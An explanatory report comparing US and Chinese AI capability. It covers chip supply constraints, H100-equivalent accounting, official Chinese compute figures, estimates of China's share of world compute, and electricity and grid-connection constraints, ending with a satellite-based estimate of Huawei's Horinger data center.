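# Comparing national AI capability when countries face different constraints

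## What is being compared, and when a constraint binds

National AI capability is a country's capacity to build AI systems and put them to use. Governments, researchers and journalists often compare it through a single total, such as electricity supply or compute (the capacity of AI chips to do the calculations that train and run AI models). These two totals rank the United States and China differently. The United States has roughly seven times China's compute, according to Dan Wang's November 2026 essay *America and China*, published in Freedom Frequency. China has about two and a half times as much generating capacity as the United States, according to *The Mirror Scarcity*, an essay on the two countries' shortages. In 2024 alone, China added roughly 370 gigawatts, most of it solar and wind, which is more than a quarter of total US installed capacity.

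AI work requires both chips and electricity, so a country's total of either one doesn't measure how much AI work it can do. How much either total matters depends on what else the country has and on where the shortage lies in the chain from chips to people using AI models.

### From chip to user

The chain begins with the processor die, the piece of silicon that carries out the calculations. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. If dies run short, more memory, money or electricity won't increase chip production before a new plant is ready.

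High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. A processor with too little HBM spends its time waiting for data. In China, a shortage of HBM limits the production of AI chips. According to *The Mirror Scarcity*, Chinese factories could make enough dies for millions of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips a year, but the HBM that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT made in 2025 was enough for only about 250,000. Huawei still produced about 800,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, by using foreign memory that Chinese firms had stockpiled or smuggled in.

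Dies and memory can't be used until packaging joins them into one working chip on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of TSMC's packaging output.

Manufacturers then mount the chips in servers and wire the servers together. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working on one task, and if the links between them are slow, the chips sit idle.

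The data center houses, cools and powers the servers. Most data centers get their electricity through a grid connection, though some operators generate their own on site. A country can have ample generation and still lack a connection where the chips are. The useful measure at this stage is time to power, the time from deciding to build a data center to having it connected and running. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, gives rough medians of 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, counted from project approval and excluding earlier planning.

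Software determines how much of the hardware's speed turns into work. Engineers call that share utilization, and hardware figures don't show how much it varies. In a test cited by Epoch AI, one program for running models produced nearly five times as much text per chip as another on the same Nvidia system. Poor software can also stop work completely. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and it went back to Nvidia.

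The last step in the chain is dividing the working compute among training new models, research experiments and serving users. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and half for serving its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. CNAS lists the options companies must choose from when compute is short: tighter limits on customers, higher prices, less research or smaller models.

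### Binding constraints and marginal value

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits output, so that more of any other input adds little or nothing. An input's marginal value, which economists also call its shadow price, is how much one more unit of it would raise output.

A workshop with 10 bicycle frames and 14 wheels can finish seven bicycles, with three frames left over, so wheels are the binding constraint. Two more wheels mean one more bicycle, so a wheel has a marginal value of half a bicycle, while an eleventh frame has a marginal value of zero. Past 20 wheels, frames bind instead. A second workshop with 7 frames and 30 wheels can also finish seven bicycles. The two have the same output, but the first ranks higher by frames and the second by wheels. Five extra frames would add nothing to the first workshop's output but would raise the second's from seven bicycles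 to twelve.

Development economists have used this reasoning for years. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2008) argued in *Growth Diagnostics* that the binding constraints on an economy differ from setting to setting, and that reformers with limited political capital should set their priorities accordingly. Much the same idea now appears in American and Chinese writing on AI. *The Weakest Link*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes AI systems as only as strong as their weakest input. Li (2026) calls electricity Washington's "shortest stave" in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. The phrase refers to a barrel, which holds water only up to the height of its shortest stave.

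Barrels and bicycles are the strict case, where nothing can replace the missing part. The limit is often softer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a laboratory whose compute for running AI research assistants grows much faster than its human staff. The marginal value of that compute falls, but not necessarily to zero.

Chip manufacturing is close to the strict case. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, sees no point in TSMC building more packaging capacity than it has silicon wafers to fill. It also estimates that if TSMC moved a quarter of the advanced wafers it had set aside for smartphones in 2026 to AI, Nvidia could get about 700,000 more Rubin processors. To get them, Nvidia would also need to find enough memory and packaging.

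Money gives a rough way to compare the marginal values of different inputs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a hypothetical American data center drawing 100 megawatts and worth about $10 billion over its life. A year's delay cost it roughly $550 million, while doubling the electricity price cost $441 million. On those numbers, a developer should accept double the electricity price to start a year sooner. The researchers call their conclusions tentative because much of the data they would need is proprietary. Prices are also a poor guide where long contracts tie up supply. CNAS notes that buyers cannot get more of some memory and processor capacity at any price.

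Sources disagree about which input binds in the United States. *The Mirror Scarcity* takes the familiar view that America has the chips and the money but lacks connected electricity. CNAS accepts that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025 but finds that chip production became the tighter one in 2026. Its evidence includes statements by executives at OpenAI, Broadcom and TSMC, as well as rental prices. Renting Nvidia's H100 chip for an hour cost more in 2026 than it had several years before, though chips normally become cheaper to rent as they age. Chiam and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their own estimates of wafer supply and demand, so the newer diagnosis is better supported. It does not hold for every company, since Microsoft was still naming energy as its main concern in late 2025, a few months before OpenAI's executives said their constraint had shifted to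 chips. The two shortages also reinforce each other, because a company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips, and chipmakers then see less reason to expand.

There is less disagreement about China. Epoch AI names HBM as the binding constraint on Huawei's near-term production and expects each chip's weaker performance to matter more by 2028.

### Installed base, annual output and capability

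Comparisons often confuse the installed base, which is the chips already running, with annual output, which is the chips made or acquired in one year. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That figure describes the installed base. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. (An H100-equivalent, or H100e, expresses a chip's peak calculation speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip.) The Huawei estimate covers one company's production in one year and excludes any chips China imports.

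The distinction matters far more for chips than for power stations. CNAS reports that production of AI compute is growing more than threefold a year. If output triples every year, the latest year accounts for about two-thirds of everything ever made, so a year-old count misses most of what exists. Old chips also usually leave service within three to six years. By comparison, China's very large additions of generating capacity in 2024 came to only about 11 percent of its installed total. A country can fall behind in chips in two or three years, but falling behind in generating capacity takes much longer.

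Chips and electricity are inputs to AI systems. Capability is what those systems can do, and it is uncertain how much capability a given set of inputs will produce. Freedom Frequency contrasts America's sevenfold lead in compute with a lead of only six to nine months in model quality. The two figures do not contradict each other, since one is a ratio of equipment and the other a gap in time, but nobody could have worked out the second from the first. Capability also depends on data, talent, the efficiency of algorithms and the kind of compute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists documented facilities but does not add them into national totals, because a national supercomputer is not equivalent to a private company's training cluster.

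### Three meanings of national AI capability

Even with perfect data, "capability" would be ambiguous, because people use the word to mean at least three things. The best measure may be different for each.

One capability being compared is the ability to train the most advanced model, which depends on how much compute a single organization can bring together. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at roughly 15 percent, OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. A country with little total compute could narrow the gap by pooling it. For the same reason, a national shortage need not constrain the largest projects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that limits on chip production are significant but unlikely to stop the biggest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030, in part because the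 major companies can take a larger fraction of the available chips.

Capability can also mean running many AI systems at once, for millions of users or for armies of automated workers. This depends on the total compute across all organizations. It also depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor, because a model repeatedly reads its stored parameters as it writes an answer. The unit of comparison therefore affects the result. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied only on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output in 2028 would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's by calculation speed and 3.2 percent by memory bandwidth. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of national AI power, counts 80 percent of a country's compute as operational when it trains models but only 40 percent when it serves users, so two countries with identical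 chips would get different scores if they split them differently between the two uses. Many in China care most about this second meaning of capability, or something close to it. Its policymakers and AI industry concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and the use of AI in the physical world, according to the analyst Kyle Chan's testimony in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

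The last meaning of national AI capability is the ability to speed up AI research itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for running the AI systems that assist them as separate inputs to that research. Training compute and data then turn better algorithms into better models. If these inputs are strong complements, so that each is of little use without the others, a shortage of any one slows the whole effort. A country's total compute is a poor measure of this ability, which depends on how much compute the laboratories hold back from their customers and whether they have the people and ideas to use it.

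### Four ways of ranking countries

National AI capability is hard to assess partly because it is unclear which factors should get the most weight and how they interact, according to *Beyond the Benchmarks*, JPMorganChase's study of the rivalry between the United States and China. There are four broad positions on what to measure. The first is to count chips, because compute is seen as the scarce input on which the rest of AI development depends. The second is to count electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in the Straits Times report *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a Chinese power buildout that could help narrow the gap with the United States. The third is to combine many inputs, including compute, energy, data and talent, so that strength in one cannot hide weakness in another. The fourth is to judge countries by results instead of inputs, such as how good their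 models are and how widely people use them.

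## The case for counting chips

People who compare countries by their chips argue that all AI work requires compute and that nothing else can make up for a lack of it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this argument in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China. In Anthropic's account, laboratories need compute to train models, run experiments that lead to better training methods, and serve customers. Talent, data and algorithms matter too, but Anthropic calls them irrelevant where compute is insufficient. Better algorithms don't get around the shortage, because researchers find them by running experiments, which use compute. A laboratory with more chips can try more ideas, so its lead in compute also gives it a lead in algorithms.

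An obvious objection to counting chips is that Chinese models are close behind American ones even though China has far fewer chips. Anthropic attributes this to talented researchers, gaps in US export controls, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The policy researcher Lennart Heim gives a simpler explanation in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their leading models, so a country with far less compute can still concentrate enough of it on one project. Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or sell them in large numbers.

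Heim argues for comparing countries by their compute rather than their best models. In Heim's view, AI systems are like "virtual employees", and the number an economy can put to work depends directly on its compute. Heim gives the United States roughly ten times China's compute, so it could put about ten times as many to work. (The chart published with the commentary gives the United States 77 percent of world compute and China 12 percent, which is closer to six and a half times.) Heim also expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025. Freedom Frequency's estimate of a six-to-nine-month American lead in late 2026 suggests that the chip shortage held back China's best models more than Heim expected.

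Anthropic claims that other inputs are irrelevant without compute, and chips are likewise useless without electricity. Counting chips rather than power plants makes sense because chips are scarcer. That is a fair description of China, where high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits chip production, and, according to CNAS, of the United States since 2026. If chips became plentiful, the argument for counting them would be much weaker.

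Many of the people who make this argument also want to restrict China's access to chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and asks for tighter export controls. Heim supports the controls, as does the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank whose chip comparisons appear below. Chip controls make sense only if chips matter a lot, so these writers have a reason to stress how important chips are. Anthropic also cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who say compute is one of their main constraints. Their testimony carries more weight because it comes from the other side, but they also have a reason to emphasize the shortage, since they want to buy American chips.

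### How researchers count chips

Chips have a practical advantage as a measure because outsiders can count them reasonably well. A few companies design most of the leading AI chips, and several of them publish revenue figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the number of chips sold from each designer's revenue and average prices, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. It assigns to China the Nvidia models designed for the Chinese market, a share of the A100 chips that Nvidia sold before the first export controls in 2022, and all of Huawei's Ascend chips.

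Epoch AI tested part of this work on CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips and publishes its power capacity. Epoch's estimate of CoreWeave's chips, combined with typical rental prices, implied revenue of $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* rates its Nvidia estimates as the most certain and those for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least. It also counts chips sold rather than chips in use. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running until weeks or months later.

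### Calculating an H100-equivalent

Adding up chips of different speeds requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which takes three steps to calculate:

1. Find the chip's peak speed in dense 8-bit operations per second. "Dense" means that the chip gets no credit for skipping over zeros. If the chip can't do 8-bit calculations, use its 16-bit speed.
2. Divide that speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second.
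3. Multiply the result by the number of chips.

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (H100e).

A B300-equivalent (B300e) uses Nvidia's newer B300 in the second step. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives server specifications that work out to 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second per B300, or about 2.3 H100e. Switching between the units scales every country's total by the same factor, so the countries' shares don't change.

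The shares can change with the number format, which is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits make calculation faster but less precise. The B300 runs three times as fast in a 4-bit format as in an 8-bit one, while Huawei's chips and Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, have no 4-bit mode. Counting each chip at its fastest format therefore raises the American total much more than the Chinese one. IFP estimated that if China received no American chips, the United States would gain 21 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026 using 8-bit speeds, and 49 times as much using 4-bit speeds. IFP mostly uses the 8-bit figures because, as of December 2025, it had found no company training large models in a way that benefited from the extra 4-bit speed.

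### China's official figures

The Chinese government publishes its own totals in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. China's "intelligent computing power" had reached 788 EFLOPS by June 2025, according to a deputy minister quoted in the Henan Provincial Government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025). Many reports of this figure omit the number format, but Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives it as 16-bit (FP16).

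At 16 bits, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. Dividing China's official total of 788 quintillion operations per second by that figure gives the equivalent of roughly 0.8 million H100s. Dividing by the H100's better-known 8-bit speed would give only 0.4 million.

Official totals can vary greatly depending on how computing power is counted. The industry ministry's earlier figure, cited by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), was 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power at the end of 2024. If both figures used the same basis, China's capacity grew almost ninefold in six months, by the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. A change of number format much more likely explains the difference, because the same chips produce a lower total when they calculate with longer numbers.

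The term "computing power" is also ambiguous. The ministry's total for all computing power at the end of 2024 was 280 EFLOPS, about three times its figure for the "intelligent" part, so using the total by mistake would roughly triple an estimate of China's AI capacity. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) defines computing power even more broadly, as the combined capacity to process information, transmit it through networks and store it. Tao notes that many data centers in western China still do mostly general-purpose computing and storage, despite the national campaign to build there.

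Official totals have since risen quickly. Global Times reports 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power at the end of 2025, and Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the total for the end of June 2026. Neither article specifies the precision, but if both figures are 16-bit, they equal about 1.6 million and 2.2 million H100s. The 2025 figure is about 50% higher than the 1,037 EFLOPS that the market research firm IDC had projected. China may have built faster than IDC expected, or the official total and IDC's projection may count different things. The growth between the two official totals is also uncertain, because the 2025 total comes from the National Data Administration and the 2026 total from the industry ministry.

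### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published estimates of China's share of world compute run from about 5 to about 15 percent. Most of the difference comes from what each estimate includes.

The 5 percent figure is Epoch AI's estimate of China's share of chip ownership at the end of 2025, a little over 1 million H100e out of about 20 million worldwide. The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold officially to companies in mainland China. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips made by smaller Chinese companies.

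These omissions are large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all the compute available to Chinese users and reached 2.8 million H100e, including about 200,000 from Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei, such as Alibaba and Cambricon, and about a million rented abroad. The rented and smuggled amounts come from simulations based on thin evidence, and ChinaTalk's range for the total runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, which worked backward from the compute that Chinese models require, came to nearly the same total.

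| Source | Period | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ownership | End of 2025 | Official sales of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips to mainland companies | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, customs records | Since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China, including Chinese-made ones | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Mostly to the end of 2025 | Owned, smuggled and rented chips | About 14% |
| Epoch AI, large clusters | May 2025 | Large groups of linked chips that researchers could identify | 15% |

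The 15 percent figure comes from a different kind of data, a list of clusters (large groups of chips wired together) that Epoch AI's researchers compiled from news articles, company announcements and research papers. In *GPU clusters*, they estimated that the list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, but they considered the shares broadly representative. They have since retired the dataset.

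With so little coverage, a modest difference in how much of each country's compute researchers could find would distort the result. If China had 7 percent of the world's compute, but the list captured twice as large a fraction of Chinese compute as of everyone else's, China's share of the list would be 13 percent. The list could also understate China's share. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) use the same data and treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure.

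The estimates' different dates also explain some of the gap. Epoch AI found that China's share of chip ownership had been falling, so an estimate for May 2025 should be somewhat higher than one for the end of the year, but seven months of decline would not take the share from 15 percent to 5.

### Do ten countries operate 79 million H100-equivalents?

A much less reliable claim also draws on the cluster data. According to a chart description on the data site Voronoi, the ten leading countries operate 496 major AI clusters, equal to 79 million H100s. The H100 figure is about four times Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world at the end of 2025.

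The number matches a ranking in TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, whose country figures add up to 79 million H100e and 496 clusters. The ranking gives the United States 39.7 million, the United Arab Emirates 23.1 million and Saudi Arabia 7.2 million. China ranks seventh with 400,000, behind France and India.

Many of those machines did not exist. Epoch AI marks each cluster in its list as operating or planned, and TRG Datacenters evidently added the two together. A planned campus in Abu Dhabi, due for completion in 2030, accounts for 20 million of the Emirates' 23.1 million. Another 2.5 million comes from a project that is part of the same campus, so the ranking appears to count it twice. Three planned sites account for nearly all of the Saudi figure, and one accounts for all of South Korea's. Epoch AI's list also includes a rumored Meta campus of 20 million H100e,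 which it labels "Unlikely". Its researchers made rough guesses at the size of many such projects from their announced electricity supply.

TRG Datacenters' own figures give reason for caution. They list about 188,000 AI chips for the Emirates, so each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s to reach the reported computing power.

Counting planned clusters alongside working ones also distorts the ranking, because countries differ in how much they announce. Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they lacked information. China has 15 percent of the compute at existing sites in the cluster data, but only about half a percent of TRG Datacenters' total, which includes planned sites.

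### Calculation speed and memory bandwidth

Even an accurate count in H100e would be an imperfect guide to how many of Heim's virtual employees a country could run, because H100e measures peak calculation speed and the number of AI workers often depends more on memory bandwidth.

A language model rereads its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a faster processor would often just wait longer for data. In training, the chip works on many tokens together, so it does far more calculation with each parameter it reads, and calculation speed is usually the limit. The same is true when a model reads a user's prompt. IFP therefore treats calculation speed as the more relevant measure for training and bandwidth as more relevant for most serving.

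Nvidia's H100 and H200 have the same peak speed, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has 40 percent more bandwidth and much more memory, and Nvidia reports that it can serve language models up to twice as fast. The gap is larger for the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. Yet ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving users. If so, China's H20s alone could do as much of that work as 1.5 million H100s, which is more than Epoch AI's figure for all the chips China owns.

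The choice of unit matters just as much for Chinese-made chips. US export rules use a measure called Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format. On IFP's specifications, the fastest version of the B300 scores 60,000 and Huawei's Ascend 910C about 12,000, so a million 910Cs equal about 200,000 B300s in calculation speed. The B300 has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second and the 910C has 3.2, so by bandwidth the same million chips equal 400,000 B300s.

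| Basis of comparison | One B300 equals | A million 910Cs equal | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Processing Performance | 5 Ascend 910Cs | 200,000 B300s | Training, if 4-bit calculation works well |
| 8-bit calculation speed | 3.3 Ascend 910Cs | 300,000 B300s | Training with the usual formats, and reading prompts |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.5 Ascend 910Cs | 400,000 B300s | Writing answers for users |

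The fivefold ratio depends on the B300's 4-bit mode. At 8-bit speeds the ratio falls to 3.3. That is close to Heim's estimate that a Chinese cluster would need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match 100,000 Nvidia B200s, which have the same 8-bit speed as the B300. None of these figures accounts for Huawei's less reliable software, which would lower the value of the 910Cs whichever speed is used.

Changing the unit can therefore double the measured value of China's domestic chips. Even if the measured value of China's entire stock doubled, the United States would still have more than three times as much total compute.

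AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps and accumulate a lot of text that the system has to keep in memory. SemiAnalysis points out that this work also depends on memory capacity and how quickly chips can pass data to one another, so bandwidth alone is an incomplete measure of serving. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Much of the newest hardware goes to American companies, so H100e may understate the American lead in running agents, even though a comparison by bandwidth alone makes China look stronger.

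### Comparing Hopper and Blackwell chips

IFP's comparison of two Nvidia chip generations shows how much the answer can vary with the task. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, and its successor, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300. IFP wanted to know how useful the H200 would be to Chinese laboratories if the United States allowed them to buy it. It measured performance per dollar, reasoning that a buyer can make up for slower chips by linking more of them together.

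For training in 8-bit formats, the H200 delivers about 70 percent of the B300's performance per dollar, so a Chinese laboratory using H200s could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for roughly 50 percent more money. If laboratories learned to train large models with 4-bit calculation, the H200's relative performance per dollar would fall to about 20 percent.

The chips are much closer for serving models. An eight-chip H200 server rented for $22.58 an hour and had 38.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, while a B300 server rented for $41.24 and had 64. The H200 therefore provided slightly more bandwidth per dollar.

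Nvidia's marketing gave a very different impression, with a claim that Blackwell served models 30 times as well as the H200. IFP traced most of that advantage to the way Nvidia set up the comparison:

- Nvidia ran the model in a 4-bit format on Blackwell and an 8-bit format on the H200, which accounts for a factor of 2.
- It linked the Blackwell chips in a large, fast network but gave the H200s fast links only in groups of eight. IFP attributes a factor of 3.5 to this.
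- It compared single chips, although a Blackwell chip costs more. Adjusting for price removes another factor of 2.5.

Together these come to about 18, which leaves Blackwell with an advantage of 1.7 times. The networking adjustment is the weakest of the three, because it assumes that H200 owners could build larger fast networks than Nvidia currently appears to sell. IFP found that the H200 could match Blackwell without such networks when users accept slower responses. For large models that must answer quickly, IFP reports that Blackwell keeps an advantage of 2.5 to 5 times, citing unnamed industry experts. Finding that the H200 is still competitive supports IFP's opposition to selling it to China, but IFP published the specifications and prices behind its main calculations.

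Performance per dollar is the right measure for a buyer who can always order more chips. A country with a fixed quota of chips would care more about performance per chip, and a country short of electricity would care about performance per kilowatt. Based on IFP's server figures, the B300 does about 50 percent more 8-bit calculation per kilowatt than the H200 but has only about 13 percent more bandwidth per kilowatt.

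## The case for counting electricity

The case for comparing countries by their electricity starts with the fact that a transmission line can carry power for decades, much longer than AI chips stay in use. A country short of chips can buy more or design better ones within a few years, but a country short of power has to wait for permits, transformers and new lines. A reader commenting on Rui Ma's *AI’s Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, an article in a newsletter about Chinese technology, gives rough estimates of two or three years to improve a chip's design and 10 to 15 years to permit and build high-voltage lines in the United States. The reader thinks China is using its surplus electricity to give its chip industry more time.

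Ten to 15 years is probably an overestimate for most projects. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, according to Yew and Wen, though waits for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Even the IEA's estimate is about twice as long as a new chip plant usually takes.

In the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Li adds that China's national grid moves cheap electricity from the regions that produce it to the places that need it. By July 2026 China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in service, and its regions could send one another more than 380 gigawatts (GW). American technology companies are increasingly building private power plants beside their data centers. Li argues that these plants help individual sites but leave the wider power shortage in place, so the United States can't make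 full use of its better chips.

*The Race to Power AI* (Pochelyntsev, 2026), an opinion article in the state-run Beijing Review, describes the policy behind the Chinese approach. Under a program called Eastern Data, Western Computing, China is moving model training and data storage to its western regions, where building and running a data center costs 50 to 70 percent of what it does in the east. Services that must respond quickly stay near their users. Pochelyntsev concedes that the power is far from clean, since coal still supplies about 70 percent of Chinese data centers' electricity.

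Some of the most alarmed supporters of this view are American. OpenAI warned of an "electron gap" with China and urged the White House to add 100 GW of generating capacity every year, about twice what the US had been adding. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centers, predicted that China would eventually have far more computing power than the rest of the world, partly because of its electricity. Mills (2026) reported in Axios that Jason Tofsky, an investment banker at Goldman Sachs, called power "probably the forever bottleneck". OpenAI and xAI would benefit from faster permits, and Tofsky's business is financing digital infrastructure. Chinese state media also have a reason to emphasize electricity, since China has plenty of it.

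### How much power each country is adding

China added 429 GW of generating capacity in a single year and the United States added 51 GW, according to Ma. Ma's summary gives the year as 2023, but 2024 is more likely because the article it summarizes, which Weijin Research published in November 2025, says "last year". *The Mirror Scarcity* gives a lower figure of 370 GW for China in 2024. On either figure, China added at least seven times as much as the United States.

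Yew and Wen report that the Chinese government plans to add another 1,500 GW of electricity capacity between 2026 and 2030. That is more than the European Union's entire capacity, though at 300 GW a year it would be slower than China's recent pace.

All of these figures are nameplate capacity, the most that a plant can produce at any moment. Average output over a year is much lower, because the sun sets, the wind drops and operators turn plants down when demand is low. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 1,200 GW, or roughly a third of its nameplate capacity. The difference matters for AI because data centers draw power day and night. If a solar farm averages a fifth of its nameplate capacity, a data center that needs a steady 100 megawatts (MW) would require 500 MW of panels, plus batteries for the night.

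Grid operators credit each plant only with the output they can rely on when supplies are tight. The SemiAnalysis study *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026) estimates that the United States is adding only about 15 GW of this firm capacity a year, and that new factories and other users need some of it too. The 15 GW is less than a third of the 51 GW nameplate figure. A similar adjustment would shrink China's additions considerably, since most of them are solar and wind.

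A national total is also a poor guide to whether power is available at a particular site. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, developers can wait up to seven years for electricity, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Spare power in another state helps only if transmission lines can carry it to the site. Even the largest American transmission corridors can carry only 6 or 7 GW over long distances, and the country built an average of 700 miles of new transmission lines a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year between 2012 and 2016.

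### What a delay costs

To see how much the wait for power matters to investors, Phillips-Robins and colleagues placed their hypothetical 100 MW data center in ten countries. For each country they estimated the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and taxes, the time needed to start operating, and the revenue over 12 years. They then averaged two cases, one in which the developer waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs the data center on gas turbines until the connection is ready.

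Delay cost more than any other outside factor tested, including a doubling of the electricity price. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost an American data center $338 million over its life, about 60 percent as much as a year's delay, and moderate tariffs on servers would cost $172 million. This is because computing equipment makes up around 80 percent of the upfront cost and sells for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land, labor or power affects only a small part of the budget. Each month of delay, by contrast, postpones nearly $200 million in revenue.

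| Country | Months from project approval to first operation | Reported wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | Not reported |
| United States | 24 | 1–3 years, but up to 7 in Northern Virginia |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 | Not reported |
| Germany | 42 | Up to 7 years |

The months in the table are lower than the grid waits suggest because they include projects that start on gas turbines. They also leave out the time spent getting the main permits, and they assume a favorable location within each country, such as Texas in the United States.

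The Emirates came first in the overall ranking, the United States second and Germany last. The gaps at the top are small. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The Emirates lead by 3.5 percent, but that figure doesn't account for the war with Iran. If a long war delayed construction by a year and raised insurance and shipping costs, the Emirates would fall to sixth.

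These results support counting how quickly a country can connect a data center, which differs from how much electricity it generates. The Emirates generate far less electricity than the United States, but their officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. The results also weaken the Chinese argument about cheap power, because price mattered less than speed. However, China was not one of the ten countries, so the model gives no direct comparison with it. The model also assumes that developers can buy all the chips they need. If the chips arrive late anyway, a late grid connection matters less.

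### Testing the case at Horinger

China's power would be a major advantage in AI if its data centers were short of electricity. A Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of how much they need. It is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, and Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its compute for Epoch AI, mainly from satellite images:

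1. They identified the cooling equipment on and around the buildings and calculated how much heat it could remove. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so this gives a rough measure of IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 MW.
2. They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapor above a cooling tower or the colored blur of a moving fan. Three of the four appeared to be in use.
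3. They assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling about four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
4. They converted the chips to H100e, counting each 910C as about 0.76.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the IT power in use at 170 MW, which covers the three operating buildings and allows for empty racks. The estimated computing capacity is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 480 H100e per megawatt at the central estimate.

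At that rate, a million H100e would need about 2.1 GW, or about 0.5 percent of the 429 GW that China added in one year. Cooling and other overheads would raise the requirement somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies officially owned about a million H100e of compute in total at the end of 2025.

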